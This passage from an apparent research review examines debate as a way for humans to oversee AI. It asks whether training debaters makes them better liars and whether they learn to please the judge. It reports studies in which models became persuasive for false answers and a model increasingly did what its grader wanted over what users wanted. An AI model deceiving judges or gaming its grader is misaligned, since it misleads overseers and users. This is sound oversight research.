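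The truth's advantage in the debates also depended on quotations that a program checked against the story. When Khan and colleagues let debaters argue without these quotations, the judge was less accurate, because the false side could lie more easily. The judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so free-form argument seems to have helped the liar more than the honest debater, at least with this judge.

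Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether these results held for other tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. They compared five debaters, again untrained, and rated each one separately on arguing for correct and incorrect answers. All five did better when arguing for the correct answer. On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, this advantage seemed slightly larger for stronger debaters. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, there was no clear trend. Stronger debaters made the judge only slightly more accurate overall.

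Picking the most persuasive of four arguments seemed to raise a debater's rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy, which looks very much like a general skill at persuasion. Noise could have hidden a small gain in accuracy, however. When the model chose its own answer and had no opponent, the judge was about equally likely to believe it whether the answer was right or wrong.

Arnesen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by having it debate itself. At each turn, they sampled two speeches for the same side and trained the model to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in that side. In each of two rounds of training, they collected 7,512 such pairs from both sides of 1,252 questions, so about half of the pairs would have compared two defences of a wrong answer. The trained model won 82.5 percent of its debates against the model it started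 from.

That comparison used an old opponent and a fixed judge, so it nearly provides the measurement described above. But each contest covered both sides of a question, and a model won if the judge's average confidence in it was above 50 percent. Suppose the judge's confidence in the trained model is 80 percent when it defends the truth and 30 percent when it defends the falsehood. It wins with an average of 55 percent, even if it lies no better than before. Arnesen and colleagues didn't report the two sides separately, so the 82.5 percent could come mostly from better honest arguments.

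The speeches give some support to this reading. After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, which gave the judge more evidence. Their success also carried over almost perfectly to a different judge, GPT-4o. But a confident tone might sway GPT-4o too, so this result shows only that their success didn't depend on the quirks of one judge.

For their consultants, the published figures are enough to work out the false side's success. Let *t* be the chance that the judge believes a consultant defending a true answer, and *f* the chance that it believes one defending a false answer. Each consultant defends the truth half the time, so:

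- win rate = (*t* + *f*)/2
- accuracy = (*t* + 1 − *f*)/2
- and therefore *f* = win rate + ½ − accuracy

Training raised the win rate from 36 to about 50 percent, while accuracy showed no clear trend and averaged 68 percent. So *f* rose from roughly 18 to 32 percent, and *t* from roughly 54 to 68 percent. The consultant became much more persuasive, about equally so for true and false answers.

The researchers suspect that the judge initially gave the model's arguments little weight partly because their style differed from that of the human and GPT-4 arguments used to train the judge. If so, some of the gain came from adopting a more familiar style, which is a general skill.

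| Experiment | How the debaters became stronger | Separate results for the false side? | Did stronger debaters make the judge more accurate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radhakrishnan, Anthropic | Reinforcement learning | Ratings, in a graph | No strong effect |
| Khan and colleagues | Selecting and revising arguments | Ratings | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Different models, and selecting arguments | Ratings | Slightly |
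| Arnesen and colleagues | Training on debates with itself | No | Yes, by 4 points |

None of the four reports how often a trained model wins with a falsehood against its older self. Radhakrishnan's separate ratings come closest.

### Learning to convince a judge of the truth

Skills that depend on the truth may also be slower to learn. In 2026 experiments with the answer key, Kenton and colleagues found that Bob learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn to convince the usual judge of the true verdict. Alice didn't learn during these runs, so his slow progress can't be due to her getting stronger.

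So having the correct answer was not enough to convince this judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to sway. They didn't examine the debates closely enough to tell. A judge that is hard to sway should resist false arguments too, so the result doesn't prove that lying is easier to learn. But ordinary debate training also rewards Bob for partial successes that have little to do with the truth, such as the occasional votes he won by asking whether a problem involved real or complex numbers.

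Another of their experiments suggests that skill at convincing a judge transfers easily to new problems. They trained the model on only a fifth of the problems, once with the answer key and once with the judge alone. With the answer key, the model did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones, but the gap was much smaller with the judge. What the model learned about pleasing the judge worked on unfamiliar problems, while much of what it learned about mathematics did not. This experiment had no opponent, and Bob might have exposed some of the tricks, but it still shows why a few successful tricks could have a large effect on the model.

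### Habits that pay in every role

The most general persuasive habit is working out what the judge wants, because the judge stays the same when the model switches from Alice to Bob and has to defend a different position.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Each version was taught that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader wanted. The run did not involve debate, but if debate training has the same effect, the model could become more attentive to the judge's preferences even as its false answers disappear.

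*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how such traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Debate gives a model two roles and many questions but usually only one judge. By this reasoning, attention to the judge should spread more easily than a skill that works only for one role or one kind of question. Varying the judge might help, since tricks that work on only one judge would succeed less often, but training would still reward tricks that work on all of them.

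### The worry about convincingness

Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. They kept the debaters in competition because debaters with a shared reward could agree on the same lie. They pointed out that ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach a model to fool whatever scores it.

The risk of collusion is a good argument for competition, and results from Arnesen and colleagues support it. The consultants they trained without an opponent became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. That argument is about which answers win, though. A model can still get better at lying when an opponent keeps its lies from winning, so competition doesn't fully answer the original worry.

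Competition also gives a losing debater a reason to gamble, though graded scores can discourage gambling. Suppose a cautious argument would always win Bob two of the judge's eight votes, while a bold lie would win all eight votes one time in ten and none otherwise. If Bob scores 1 for a majority and 0 otherwise, the lie averages 0.1 and the cautious argument scores 0. If he scores his share of the votes, the cautious argument scores 0.25 and the lie still averages 0.1. But Irving and colleagues saw a benefit in some risks, because a debater who is losing may search harder for a subtle argument that turns out to be right.

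Another proposed change would make debaters less likely to defend earlier lies. A new pair of debaters could take each turn, with rewards that depend only on their own statements. A new debater would then have no stake in its predecessor's mistake and could correct it. But the judge would have to assess each statement separately, which may be much harder than deciding who won the whole debate.

Changes like these affect what happens inside a debate, but people usually talk to a model with no opponent present. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested how well language models could persuade people of true and false claims in conversation. When people weren't confident of their initial answer, the models were equally persuasive for true and false claims. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth.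 Such people were uncommon, since only 21 percent of initial answers were given with at least 90 percent confidence, and 45 percent of those were wrong.

In the same study, language models were more persuasive than humans overall, but telling the truth gave them less of an advantage than it gave humans. The paper suggests that this advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found the opposite when an opponent could answer back.
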